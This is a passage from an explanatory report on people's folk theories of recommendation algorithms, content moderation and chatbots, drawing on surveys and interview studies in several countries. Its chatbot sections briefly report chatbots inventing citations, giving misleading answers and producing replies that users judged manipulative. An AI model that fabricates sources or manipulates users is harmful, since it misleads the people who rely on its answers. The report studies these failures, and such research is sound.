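Black and white respondents reported removals at about the same rate, but more of the Black respondents suspected suppression. TikTok usually explains a removal to the user, whereas users infer suppression from a low number of views. The difference could mean that TikTok quietly hides Black users' videos instead of deleting them, or that Black users are quicker to suspect suppression. The survey doesn't show which is true, and the 20% is only nine people.

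The groups also differed in what they believed about the algorithm in general. Transgender respondents agreed more strongly than everyone else that TikTok censors at least some posts about minority experiences, averaging 3.79 against 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nonbinary people agreed more than women, and women more than men. But 3.31 is still above the scale's midpoint, so this looks like a widespread theory that some groups hold more firmly, rather than one peculiar to transgender people.

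Personal experience explains little of the difference. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to think that TikTok censors posts about social justice, although none of them reported losing such a post. Ungless and colleagues think people also learn from other users' stories, from noticing that some topics never appear on the app, and from life offline. This is plausible, but with only 24 nonbinary respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real difference in experience.

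Marginalised users didn't always report more removals. In the statistical model, straight men's odds of reporting one were about twice those of straight women. Half of the men who reported a removal said the removed content included something people might find offensive, so they may have had less reason to feel wronged. The survey finding that best fits the leaked documents is that disabled respondents reported more removals and more suppression than others, even among people who had posted on controversial topics.

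The questionnaire may have encouraged some of these beliefs. It used the word "censorship", which Ungless and colleagues admit sounds worse than "moderation", and its example of suppression was a video with very few views, which almost anyone who posts has had. Everybody read the same text, so it probably raised the totals more than it affected the gaps between groups, unless people who already felt mistreated responded to it more strongly. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons without predicting the results, so a few of the differences are likely due to chance.

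### Status and "the masses" in India

Knowing about algorithms can be a mark of status. The University of Michigan's *Pranav Malhotra publishes new article on urban Indians' beliefs about algorithms* introduces a 2026 study of this, for which Malhotra interviewed 30 urban Indians, mostly upper-middle-class people in Delhi, between May and August 2024. Malhotra saved the word "algorithm" for the last questions, but most participants brought it up themselves.

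Many participants were sure that other people knew less. One said the concept of an algorithm is "just beyond their comprehension" for the masses. Participants used "the masses" for villagers, people who read poorly, and low earners such as street hawkers. They also ranked the platforms by who used them. A woman with a clothing business said Instagram "has better people", while Facebook was for the masses. Malhotra therefore treats knowledge of algorithms as cultural capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for cultural resources that give a person standing.

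If this is right, high-status people have a reason to overstate their awareness of algorithms in surveys where they rate themselves, at least where such knowledge brings prestige. But Malhotra, who comes from the same class as the participants, acknowledges that they may have been drawing a line between "us" and "them" for the interviewer's benefit. The study also included no street hawkers, so it didn't test what they know. Nor can it show that well-off Indians look down on other users more than well-off Norwegians do.

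*You Belong to Gutters, Not Facebook or Twitter* (2026) covers a very different group of Indians, the Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. They describe how algorithms, platform policies and other users conceal their history, and how they recover it through their own archives and online activism. Their account is closer to the strainer theory than to anything Malhotra heard in Delhi. The two studies asked about different things, so this contrast doesn't establish a class difference.

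### Spotify as a friend in Costa Rica

Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues, in *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), wanted to know which folk theories are specific to a place. They interviewed 30 heavy Spotify users in Costa Rica, projecting each person's account on a screen and asking why the app had recommended particular music. In focus groups, 22 more people drew pictures of how Spotify works.

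Two theories of Spotify stood out, and some people moved between them. Participants with the "buddy" theory pictured Spotify as a person who watches what they do in order to help. They drew it with eyes, legs or a smile, and thought it recommended what similar people listened to. Some doubted its sincerity. "He laughs with me, but he is not feeling anything behind that smile," said one woman, Maria. Participants with the machine theory drew boxes and circles. They thought Spotify worked out each listener's individual taste if the listener trained it.

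People with different theories used Spotify differently. Those who saw it as a machine felt obliged to tap the heart on songs they liked, follow artists and play certain music repeatedly so that Spotify would detect the pattern. Those who saw it as a buddy mostly accepted its suggestions, but began to ignore or avoid them when they found it too pushy.

Siles and colleagues explain the buddy theory partly by Costa Rican culture. Costa Ricans value harmony, so they consider a friend who keeps offering unwanted advice "intense", and they judge Spotify by the same standard. Costa Rica also abolished its army in 1948 and has no history of large-scale state surveillance, which may be why participants found being watched only "a bit scary". The explanation would be more convincing with evidence from a second country. If it is right, people in a country with a history of such surveillance should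 find the buddy much less friendly.

For Siles's later study *Learning to like TikTok . . . and not*, 43 people kept diaries about TikTok for a month. They too talked about "training" the app, and its recommendations suited them better in some periods than in others. A single interview would catch a person in only one of these periods. In *Living with Algorithms*, a book on Netflix, Spotify and TikTok in Costa Rica, Siles argues that the relationship between users and algorithms is more balanced than claims of total control suggest. The interviewer in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Living With Algorithms In Costa Rica* (2025) got the impression from the book that users were rather docile. Both readings are defensible, because someone who trains an app steers it but also does unpaid work for it and gives it more data.

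### Which beliefs travel

Several of the same beliefs turn up in places with little else in common.

| Belief | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The feed follows what the user does | United States, Germany, Costa Rica, India |
| The company is mainly after money | Norway, Germany, Costa Rica, India |
| Users can train the system | United States, Costa Rica, India |
| Phones or apps listen to conversations | Costa Rica, India |
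| The system is like a person | Costa Rica, India |
| Algorithms connect users to the wider world | Costa Rica, India |
| WhatsApp messages change the Instagram feed | India |
| A recommender should be as discreet as a good friend | Costa Rica |

An empty cell in the table is weak evidence that a group lacks a theory, because nobody asked all these groups the same questions. Norwegians, for example, might well agree that phones listen to them. Theories that appear in several groups are more informative, particularly the belief that a feed responds to what the user does. People in four countries probably hold that belief because it is roughly true and easy to notice. Siles and colleagues suggest that people may come to the machine theory in another way, since it closely resembles how streaming companies describe their own products.

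Beliefs that look local may just reflect which apps people use. Malhotra connects the WhatsApp theory to the app's central role in communication in India. Meta owns both WhatsApp and Instagram, so anyone who uses both could form the same suspicion.

Malhotra also found that some participants thought their friends' activity affected their own feeds, and suggests that this reflects the importance of interdependence in Indian culture. But a young person DeVito and colleagues interviewed at an American university also noticed that strangers' posts appeared when a friend commented on them. The simplest explanation is that platforms do use friends' activity, and that people in both countries noticed.

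Cultural explanations are also hard to refute when they can account for opposite results. A few of Malhotra's participants said that users alone are responsible for what they see, which Malhotra connects with karma, the idea that a person's actions determine their fate. Another participant said that Instagram had her *kundli*, a birth chart used in astrology. Malhotra connects this with karma too, because karma also suggests destiny. The first connection is stronger because a participant suggested it himself.

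Culture seems to affect what people compare algorithms to more than how they think algorithms work. An Indian who says that Instagram has her birth chart and a Costa Rican who draws Spotify with a big eye both believe that the system knows a lot about them. The comparison may still matter, because people who see the system as a nosy friend may feel more able to argue with it than people who compare it to astrology.

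### Age

There is less evidence on age. Surveys show that older people are less often aware of algorithms, but not whether those who are aware explain them differently from young people. The participants in the Spotify and moderation interviews were all adults, and the oldest was 62. Ungless and colleagues asked for people's ages but didn't compare beliefs by age.

In Malhotra's interviews, younger participants were more likely to say that algorithms are addictive, trap people among opinions like their own or leave users with little control. Malhotra suggests that alarmed news coverage of young Indians and social media may have influenced them. They may also have been describing their own experience, if they spend more time on the apps. The interviews covered 30 people of all ages, so there can't have been many in each age group, and this is only weak evidence of a difference by age.

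Teenagers learn about algorithms much as adults do, by trial and error and from people around them, but they may want different things from a theory. Carla, a 52-year-old auditor in Costa Rica, believed that Spotify averages what most people listen to, and she used it to find out what young people were playing. A teenager with the same theory might avoid its recommendations for fear of sounding like everybody else.

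Even a large difference between teenagers' and pensioners' theories would be hard to interpret. If a 15-year-old girl who uses TikTok says her feed depends on how long she watches, and a grandmother who uses Facebook says hers depends on her friends, both may be describing their own app correctly. To find an effect of age, researchers would have to compare people who use the same app about equally often. They would also need to repeat the study years later to see whether the girl's generation keeps its theories or grows out of them. Young children may know what an app will do without being able to explain it, so an interviewer would probably have to replace the questions with a task, such as predicting which of two videos will come up next.

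### A study that could show a difference

A better study would compare how common one belief is in two groups, such as the belief that TikTok hides videos by disabled people, among disabled and non-disabled users. Researchers would recruit both groups in the same way from everyone who posts on the app, because a call for people with complaints about moderation would fill both groups with believers. If 60% of disabled users and 45% of others hold the belief, the study would need about 175 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. Fifteen interviews are too few to detect that gap, but interviews are the best way to find out which beliefs to ask about.

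The survey should first ask an open question, such as why some videos get very few views, before it mentions disability, censorship or algorithms. Assistants who don't know which group each person belongs to would sort the answers. Participants would then see the statement that TikTok hides disabled people's videos and say whether they agree. If the groups differ on the statement but not in their open answers, disabled users may find the idea more believable without having it in mind when they use the app. Asking again six months later would show who still held the belief.

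The researchers would also need to know what people post. In the British survey, four men and no women reported losing a political post, but men were also twice as likely to have posted one, and this accounted for the whole difference. Participants can download their TikTok records and share them, which is more reliable than memory. The study should then report the overall gap between the groups, which shows where the belief is more common, and the gap among people who post similar things, which helps explain why. The overall gap would still be real even if the second one were small.

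None of this would show whether the belief is true. To test it, Ungless and colleagues suggest experiments like those political scientists have used to study censorship in China. For instance, disabled and non-disabled presenters could post the same recipes from new accounts at the same times, repeating this often enough for chance differences to average out. If the disabled presenters got fewer views, disabled users might hold the belief more often simply because they had more chances to notice the difference.

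## How people think chatbots work

Unlike a TikTok user who suspects the app of hiding her videos, a chatbot user can ask the system how it works and get a fluent answer, though few people seem to do this. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students in London use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and none asked it how it produced its answers. Asking might not have helped, because a chatbot generates explanations of itself the same way it generates everything else, and they can be just as wrong.

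Conversation can also lead people to compare a system to a person. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people can apply the same mental habits to a chatbot that they use when talking to each other. Some people see a system as a person even when it doesn't talk, like the Costa Ricans who drew Spotify with a smile. But a chatbot, unlike Spotify, writes "I think" and "I'm sorry", and its users can have beliefs about what it knows, wants or feels, as well as about how it works and its maker's aims.

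### A database, a script or a guess

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about AI. They published the full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the answers about chatbots.

Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew how. When asked what the AI does when it responds to a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as right, that the AI uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next.

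Even the 28% may overstate what people know. Someone choosing at random from four answers would be right 25% of the time, so we can't tell how many of the 28% knew the answer. Guessing explains the 45% much less well. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. This isn't surprising, because an answer looks the same on screen however the system produced it.

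People were also unsure how AI learns to write. 39% gave the intended answer, that it read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. This last group is partly right, since developers also train chatbots on sample conversations.

Only 51% knew that AI "hallucinating" means it makes things up. Another 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The question seems to have tested whether people knew a piece of jargon, so it may not support Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the term. People who don't use chatbots did slightly better than those who do (52% against 49%), but a gap this small could easily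 be due to chance.

### When looking things up is the right answer

Many chatbots look things up. If someone asks about tomorrow's trains to Leeds, the chatbot may search the web before it replies. Word prediction explains how it writes the reply, but not where it got the train times.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as one. Lin agrees that the models predict tokens, but says this doesn't fully describe a product that also has search and other tools. In one test of factual questions, adding search results made the answers of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 33% to 49% more accurate without any change to the model itself.

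Lin argues that experts can hold folk theories too, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the person who gives it. One of Lin's examples is a warning from the Association for Psychological Science that language models can generate text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that the warning leaves out search and checking. This objection seems harsh, because the association warned only that models can generate such text, which is true.

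The Searchlight question didn't offer an answer such as "it searches the web and writes a reply from what it finds". Someone who had watched a chatbot do this would probably have picked the database answer as the closest of the four options. That answer is wrong in its details, since the web isn't a store of exact answers and the chatbot composes its reply. But the 45% who chose it probably include people with quite different ideas, some of them nearly right.

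Search and chatbots are also becoming harder to tell apart. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults said they see these summaries at least sometimes. TechSpot reports a Pew finding that 49% of US adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that most people use them to search for information.

A question about what chatbots can get wrong would stay valid longer than one about how they work. For example, researchers could ask whether a chatbot can cite a source that doesn't exist. It can, with or without web search, and users need to know this whatever they think happens inside the system.

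### Copilot as a search engine

Seymour and colleagues had the London students use Copilot in Microsoft's web browser to find out about the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. Most often, the students held a lookup theory, in which Copilot ran a web search on their prompt (the text they typed in) and summarised the results. This is close to how it worked, and Copilot displayed messages that hinted at it, such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho".

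They widely agreed that Copilot chose information by popularity, but meant different things by "popularity". One meant the top Google results, another the websites with the most clicks, and a third whatever most pages about honey repeat. Many were wary of links that advertisers might have paid for, as they were with ordinary search results.

Mishra suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers will trust it too much. This is plausible for someone who imagines a database of checked facts, but the students imagined the web, where they already expected adverts and unreliable pages.

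But the students were much less cautious about citations. When Copilot gave a link for a factual claim, most took the link itself as enough evidence and didn't feel a need to open it. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and thought a link looked reliable because it seemed to come from the health service. The interviewer asked what the website was about, and it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, under the name Sage and Thyme. The student was confused and began to doubt the answer, but still thought it was probably correct because it sounded logical.

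When students did check an answer, they usually used a search engine. This is a good way to check whether a paper exists. It works less well for a false claim that Copilot took from the web, because the search may lead to the same page or show another AI summary above the results.

### Theories of prompting

People also have theories about how to word their requests to chatbots. Some of the students gave as much detail as possible because they believed this would get them a detailed answer. Some split a task into several short prompts because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Others wrote as they would to a person. The students had learned mostly by trial and error, with some help from friends and social media, and nobody mentioned a chatbot company's own advice. One had learned online to tell ChatGPT to "assume you're an expert" before asking it to read a paper.

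When Copilot gave a poor answer, the students often blamed their own wording. This makes a theory about prompting hard to disprove, because users can explain any failure by saying the prompt wasn't good enough yet. The students also commonly believed that Copilot would give the same answer to the same question later if its sources hadn't changed. That belief fits a search engine better than a system that usually picks each word at random from the more likely options.

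Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer six times out of ten, however people word the question. Someone who gets a bad answer and rewrites the prompt has the same chance of a good answer as before, but if they get one, they will probably credit the new wording. Chatbot users can at least test whether the wording helped, which Anna couldn't do with her diet videos. As long as the chatbot doesn't carry anything over between chats, they can try each wording in 20 new chats and count the good answers, though hardly anyone will do this for a restaurant recommendation.

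People also bring habits from other systems to chatbots. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reports that frequent ChatGPT users wrote in a direct and detached way, people with more experience of search engines treated each message as a separate query, and frequent users of voice assistants tended to give commands. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which people built theories of chatbots from their own experience, from analogies with familiar objects, and from what they took terms like "machine learning" to mean. These theories influenced how they used the chatbots.

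Prompts have also changed over time. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the request to leaving the system to infer it. For example, a tenant might once have typed "Write a polite email asking my landlord to fix the boiler" and might now type "boiler broken again, landlord not answering".

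Šekrst and Karlić take this as a sign that users have changed their model of what ChatGPT can work out. Their guess is reasonable, but the prompts don't come from the same people in both years, and people who publish their chats may not be typical. Users could also have found that short prompts work and formed no view of why.

Even careful experiments can mislead users about the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that people may attribute a chatbot's behaviour to the model when the company's hidden instructions caused it. If a company has told its chatbot to keep answers brief, a user may conclude that the model can't write long ones.

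### The chatbot as a mind

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 and saw it give meaningless answers to their requests. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models interpreted these answers as errors, while novices thought the machine was acting of its own accord. ChatGPT had seemed polite and soothing before the meaningless answers, but afterwards it seemed like either an obscure alien or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity.

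The two groups could have expected the same politeness from ChatGPT and still reacted differently, because only one of them had a theory in which nonsense is a normal fault. It isn't clear how far the finding applies to everyday use, since the study was small, the model is now old, and nonsense is easier to notice than a false answer in good English.

Descriptions of chatbots can also change how much of a mind people attribute to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed people videos about language models. Presenting the models as companions affected how strongly viewers believed the models could have intentions or remember things. The result held in a follow-up with 604 people, and the videos also had some effect on how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions.

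Beliefs about a chatbot's mind affect whom people blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that some users attributed manipulative replies to the chatbot's own intentions or social motives, and that such explanations determined whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves. For *Banal Deception*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users who had received false or misleading answers. Half held the designers responsible, while 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose the users. Those who chose ChatGPT didn't necessarily think it had meant to deceive them, since people also blame objects without intentions, such as a car that won't start.

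People may also treat a chatbot socially without believing that it has a mind. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the chats of 36 American undergraduates. Apologies by ChatGPT in one week were the best predictor of more use the next week, ahead of success at any kind of task. The researchers think students find it rewarding when the chatbot admits a fault and fixes it. But a chatbot mostly apologises after a user complains, and students who bother to complain may already be the more committed users. The chats also can't show whether students thought ChatGPT was sorry.

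### One false citation, three readers

Three invented people, Owen, Priya and Ruth, ask a chatbot whether magnesium helps with leg cramps at night. It tells all three that magnesium helps, and cites a 2019 trial by Keller and Ward that does not exist.

Owen thinks the chatbot looks up answers in a database, so he assumes the trial it cited exists, and he buys magnesium. If he later searched for the trial and found nothing, he might blame a paywall or a misspelt name, because he thinks the chatbot must have got the citation from somewhere.

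Priya thinks the chatbot predicts words. She knows it can easily produce a citation with two surnames and a year even when no such trial exists, so she searches for the paper before relying on it. When she can't find it, she ignores the citation and looks for an answer elsewhere. But if she applies her theory too broadly, she may also dismiss a real trial that a chatbot has found on the web.

Ruth pictures the chatbot as a well-read mind and assumes it has read the trial it cited. When she asks, "Are you sure?", the chatbot apologises and cites a different trial. Ruth may trust the second trial more because the chatbot has admitted a mistake, or she may decide the chatbot lied and stop using it.

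| Part of the example | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Owen trusts the citation without checking | Fairly good for citations in general: most of Seymour and colleagues' students did this |
| He still trusts the answer when the source fails | Weak: one student, with a real but irrelevant link |
| Priya sees a fault where Ruth sees a lie | Indirect: Rapp and colleagues found a similar split, but over obvious nonsense |
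| Priya checks because of her theory | None |
| The apology wins Ruth back | Indirect: Ammari and colleagues link apologies to later use, but not to beliefs |

Priya's checking is the most doubtful part. Everyone in Zhan and colleagues' survey knew from experience that ChatGPT could mislead them, but only 9% always checked its answers, and 44% did so occasionally. After receiving misleading answers, 54% went on using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. The 7% is probably too low, because the researchers only recruited people who had used ChatGPT in the past six months. The most common problems were oversimplified and outdated answers, which are less alarming than an invented trial. Even so, knowing that a chatbot can be wrong isn't enough to make most people check everything, and doing so would remove much of the reason for using one.

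Mistakes of this kind can have serious consequences. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), a survey of 500 American users of language models, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on one. But nobody has shown that people with Owen's theory make more such mistakes than people with Priya's.

The Searchlight data could provide a first test, because the same people answered the questions about databases and hallucination. If those who chose the database were less likely to know that AI makes things up, that would give Mishra's worry some support. In a better test, researchers could teach a random half of the participants how word prediction works, give everyone the same answer with a false citation, and record who looks for the cited trial. Random assignment matters because people who already understand word prediction may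 also be more used to checking sources.

### Where the data goes

Users also have theories about who receives what they type. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 Americans to book a hotel with Google's Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and with ChatGPT, which used the travel site Expedia. Participants stopped before completing the booking and drew a diagram of where they thought their details had gone. Their drawings of Gemini reflected four mental models.

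| Model | Where the details go | People | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To Gemini, which does the main work and exchanges data with Google | 4 | Trust in Google doesn't extend to Gemini |
| Medium | Through Gemini to Google, which arranges the booking | 4 | Trust in Google extends to Gemini, though they are separate |
| Representation | To Google, because Gemini is Google | 4 | Trust or distrust of Google applies equally to Gemini |
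| Agent | Through Gemini straight to the booking service | 9 | Google isn't in the picture |

The representation model led participants to opposite decisions. One refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another wasn't very concerned because Google was a familiar company.

All 21 participants used the agent model for ChatGPT. They noticed Expedia's logo and concluded that ChatGPT passed their details to Expedia. Twenty had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think participants trusted ChatGPT more because their model of it was simpler and more consistent.

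The study's own data are evidence that people's mental model of a chatbot doesn't fully explain their worry. Nine people used the agent model for both chatbots, but eight of them worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT, so something else must have made the difference. One possible cause is Google's reputation for collecting data. Another is that with ChatGPT, people expected to finish the booking on Expedia's own site, and six said that ChatGPT hadn't asked them for sensitive information.

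Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. The agent model leaves out the company that runs the chatbot, so a traveller who pictures only ChatGPT and Expedia has no reason to ask what data OpenAI keeps.

### What a chatbot remembers

Some people think a chatbot learns from everything they tell it, and others think it remembers nothing. Lin counts both as misconceptions because they mix up three kinds of memory. Suppose a woman mentions her nut allergy while asking for a recipe. The model can use that information as long as that part of the conversation fits within the model's text limit. The product may also save a note about the allergy and insert it into later chats. The model's parameters don't change while she chats, but the company may use the conversation to train a later model.

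Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves information from chats. Some thought the memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group, often with some technical knowledge, thought the system summarised what they wrote and picked out points to keep, which is close to how the feature works. Many admitted they didn't know how it worked, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

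These beliefs affect what users do and worry about. Users who think memory ends with the conversation start a new chat when the chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. This works if the instruction is only in the old chat, but not if the product has saved it as a note. Users who think memory means training worry that their private information will become a permanent part of the model and reach other people. The memory feature doesn't train the model, but the worry is reasonable because a company may separately train on its users' chats. Deleting a saved note may not prevent that, so users who want to keep something private need to find out both what the product saves and whether the company trains on their chats.

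### Chatbots that act

Memory becomes harder to follow when a chatbot works as an agent, carrying out a task by running programs or using websites. A programmer's agent may draw on the current conversation, saved notes and files of standing instructions. For *MemoSync* (2026), researchers had 12 programmers review all of these for a recent project and asked whether they could tell which memory the agent was using.

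Suppose a programmer tells an agent to stop using an old payment system, but a saved note still says to use it, so the agent goes back to the old system the next day. If the programmer thinks of the agent as a forgetful colleague, he will repeat the instruction more firmly. If he thinks the agent's behavior depends on how the instruction is worded, he may reword it. Either could work for a while, but the note could cause the same mistake again until someone deletes it.

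Research on what ordinary people believe about agents has barely begun, and *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop proposal, still focuses on methods for studying such beliefs. A good place to start would be what people think an agent will do without asking them first. A mistake about this can have more serious consequences than an unexpected answer from a chatbot, because the agent may already have acted, for example by booking a hotel.

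## What people take "AI" to mean

Chatbots are what Americans most often think of first when they hear "AI", but most Americans think of something else. In February 2026, 5,119 US adults told Pew in a few words what type of artificial intelligence first comes to mind. Pew had never asked this before, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). The full results from Pew Research Center (2026) sort the answers into 20 named categories, including these:

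| First thing that came to mind | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| Internet and technology generally | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |
| Social media | 2% |
| Driverless cars | Under 0.5% |
| Something outside the named categories | 16% |
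| No answer | 8% |

Two respondents picked at random would give answers in the same named category only about one time in ten. Some of the categories overlap, since people who wrote "ChatGPT" and people who wrote "LLMs" may have meant the same thing. Even if we merge chatbots, images and generative AI, two respondents would match only about one time in five. Only 2% mentioned social media, even though the feed is the algorithm that many people deal with most.

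People's first association with "AI" isn't their definition of it, though. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator*, one of the films respondents mentioned, doesn't necessarily believe that such a machine exists. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may readily agree that spam filters use AI too.

The form of the question also affects the answer. In August 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what came to mind when they thought of AI, first in their own words and then from a list of ten options. In the open answers, people most often mentioned chatbots, robots and virtual assistants. From the list, 20% chose robotic automation systems, 13% text-generation tools and 10% customer support chatbots. Robotics ranked first only because the list split chatbots between two options, which together drew 23%. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults tended to choose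 text-generation tools.

### AI at work and at home

People may also mean different things by "AI" in different parts of their lives. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) studies how non-experts define AI when nobody has explained the term to them. The researchers ran two national surveys in the United States, one about AI in the workplace and one about AI in everyday life, and used software to analyse what people wrote. Workers emphasised efficiency and automation, while people in the everyday life survey connected AI with a wide variety of technologies they used.

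A hospital clerk might define AI at work as software that will do part of her job faster, and at home use the same word for the speaker in her kitchen. The surveys are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they compare two groups of people. A survey would have to ask the same people both questions to show that their definitions change between work and home.

People who trusted AI more defined it more positively, and the tone of the definitions was also related to personality and social background. Trust and people's idea of AI could each influence the other. A woman who thinks of AI as the program that found her tumour has a reason to trust it, while someone who distrusts technology companies may think of surveillance cameras first. A researcher who asks both people whether they trust "AI" is asking them about different things.

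### One list of products, four words

An experiment from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, shows how much the word itself matters. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. They asked a random quarter of them which of ten applications used "artificial intelligence (AI)". They asked the others the same question about one of "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Nobody got a definition. According to the researchers, all ten applications used AI or machine learning.

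| Share who selected it | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 47% | 36% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

The report's *Appendix C* tests each application separately and finds that the word made a difference for nine of the ten. The exception was social robots, which 64% selected for AI and 62% for robotics. Respondents evidently didn't treat the four words as synonyms, even though many would have struggled to explain how AI differs from machine learning.

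The percentages are less reliable than the gaps between them. Among people given the word "robotics", only 68% selected "industrial robots used in manufacturing", even though the item includes the word "robots". Some respondents clearly weren't reading carefully, and those who finished the survey unusually fast or slowly tended to select fewer items. If carelessness hid about a third of the true answers for every item, the 28% for recommendations would really be about 41%, which is still a minority.

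Zhang and Dafoe suggest two other explanations for the low numbers. One is that people didn't know what technology these products use. The other is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something AI once it has become ordinary. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained of this: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." But the AI effect doesn't explain why 63% selected virtual assistants, which were already familiar in 2018. Virtual assistants answer in a human voice, unlike recommendations, which appear on a screen, and this difference may matter more than how ordinary a product is.

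Zhang and Dafoe tested in a separate experiment whether the word changes opinions. They asked people whether they agreed that a technology "requires careful management", and randomly varied whether the statement was about AI, robots, or AI and robots.

| The statement was about | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI | 84% |
| AI and robots | 82% |
| Robots | 82% |

These differences are small enough to be chance, though with about 660 people for each wording, the experiment could also have missed a real gap of a few points. In the experiment with the ten applications, 40% said industrial robots used AI and 68% said they used robotics, so Americans don't seem to think AI and robots are the same thing. The answers here were probably similar because nearly everyone agrees that powerful machines need careful management, and people would probably say the same about other powerful machines, such as cranes.

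People can therefore have different things in mind and still give the same answer, at least to a question this bland. Other experiments, such as those in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), test whether the term used for a particular system changes how people judge it.

### Good and bad examples of AI

Psychologists use the term typicality for how good an example of a category people consider something to be. A robin and a penguin are both birds, but few people picture a penguin when they hear that a bird is sitting on the fence. Typicality is useful for categories with unclear boundaries, where a yes-or-no question misses differences of degree. Two people can agree that a spam filter is AI, while one thinks it is an excellent example and the other thinks it barely counts.

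In May and June 2020, Fortuna and Gorbaniuk asked 173 IT professionals and 338 other people in Poland to rate how typical 50 examples were of AI, from 1 (very poor example) to 7 (very good example). Participants saw a name and a photo of each example (*What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, 2022).

| Example | Professionals' rating (rank) | Laypeople's rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 6.11 (1st) | 5.88 (1st) |
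| Facial recognition | 5.94 (2nd) | 5.71 (5th) |
| Neural network | 5.93 (3rd) | 4.44 (43rd) |
| Skynet/Terminator | 5.46 (7th) | 4.88 (30th) |
| Chatbot | 5.39 (10th) | 5.53 (7th) |
| Police robot | 5.32 (11th) | 5.84 (2nd) |
| Humanoid robot | 4.90 (25th) | 5.42 (10th) |
| Video recommendation algorithm | 4.38 (30th) | 4.46 (42nd) |
| Product recommendation software | 4.08 (35th) | 3.79 (50th) |

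Fortuna and Gorbaniuk conclude that professionals rate "invisible AI" (software working behind the scenes) highly, while laypeople prefer "visible AI" (machines they can see). The rankings give this some support. Of the 15 robots on the list, 13 ranked higher among laypeople than among professionals, and laypeople ranked product recommendations last.

But the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Both groups put self-driving cars first, and laypeople also ranked facial recognition, chess programs and chatbots among their top seven. Professionals ranked the Terminator far higher than laypeople did, which doesn't fit the idea that they think of AI as software. Laypeople rated video recommendations slightly higher than professionals did, but these rank lower among laypeople because laypeople also rated most of the other examples higher.

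The largest difference, 40 places for the neural network, may mostly reflect vocabulary. A neural network is the kind of program behind most modern AI, including language models. Laypeople rated its familiarity 3.45 on a 7-point scale, while professionals rated it 5.11. Someone who has barely heard of neural networks can't judge whether they are a good example of AI. The photos may also have contributed, since a neural network is much harder to photograph than a police robot.

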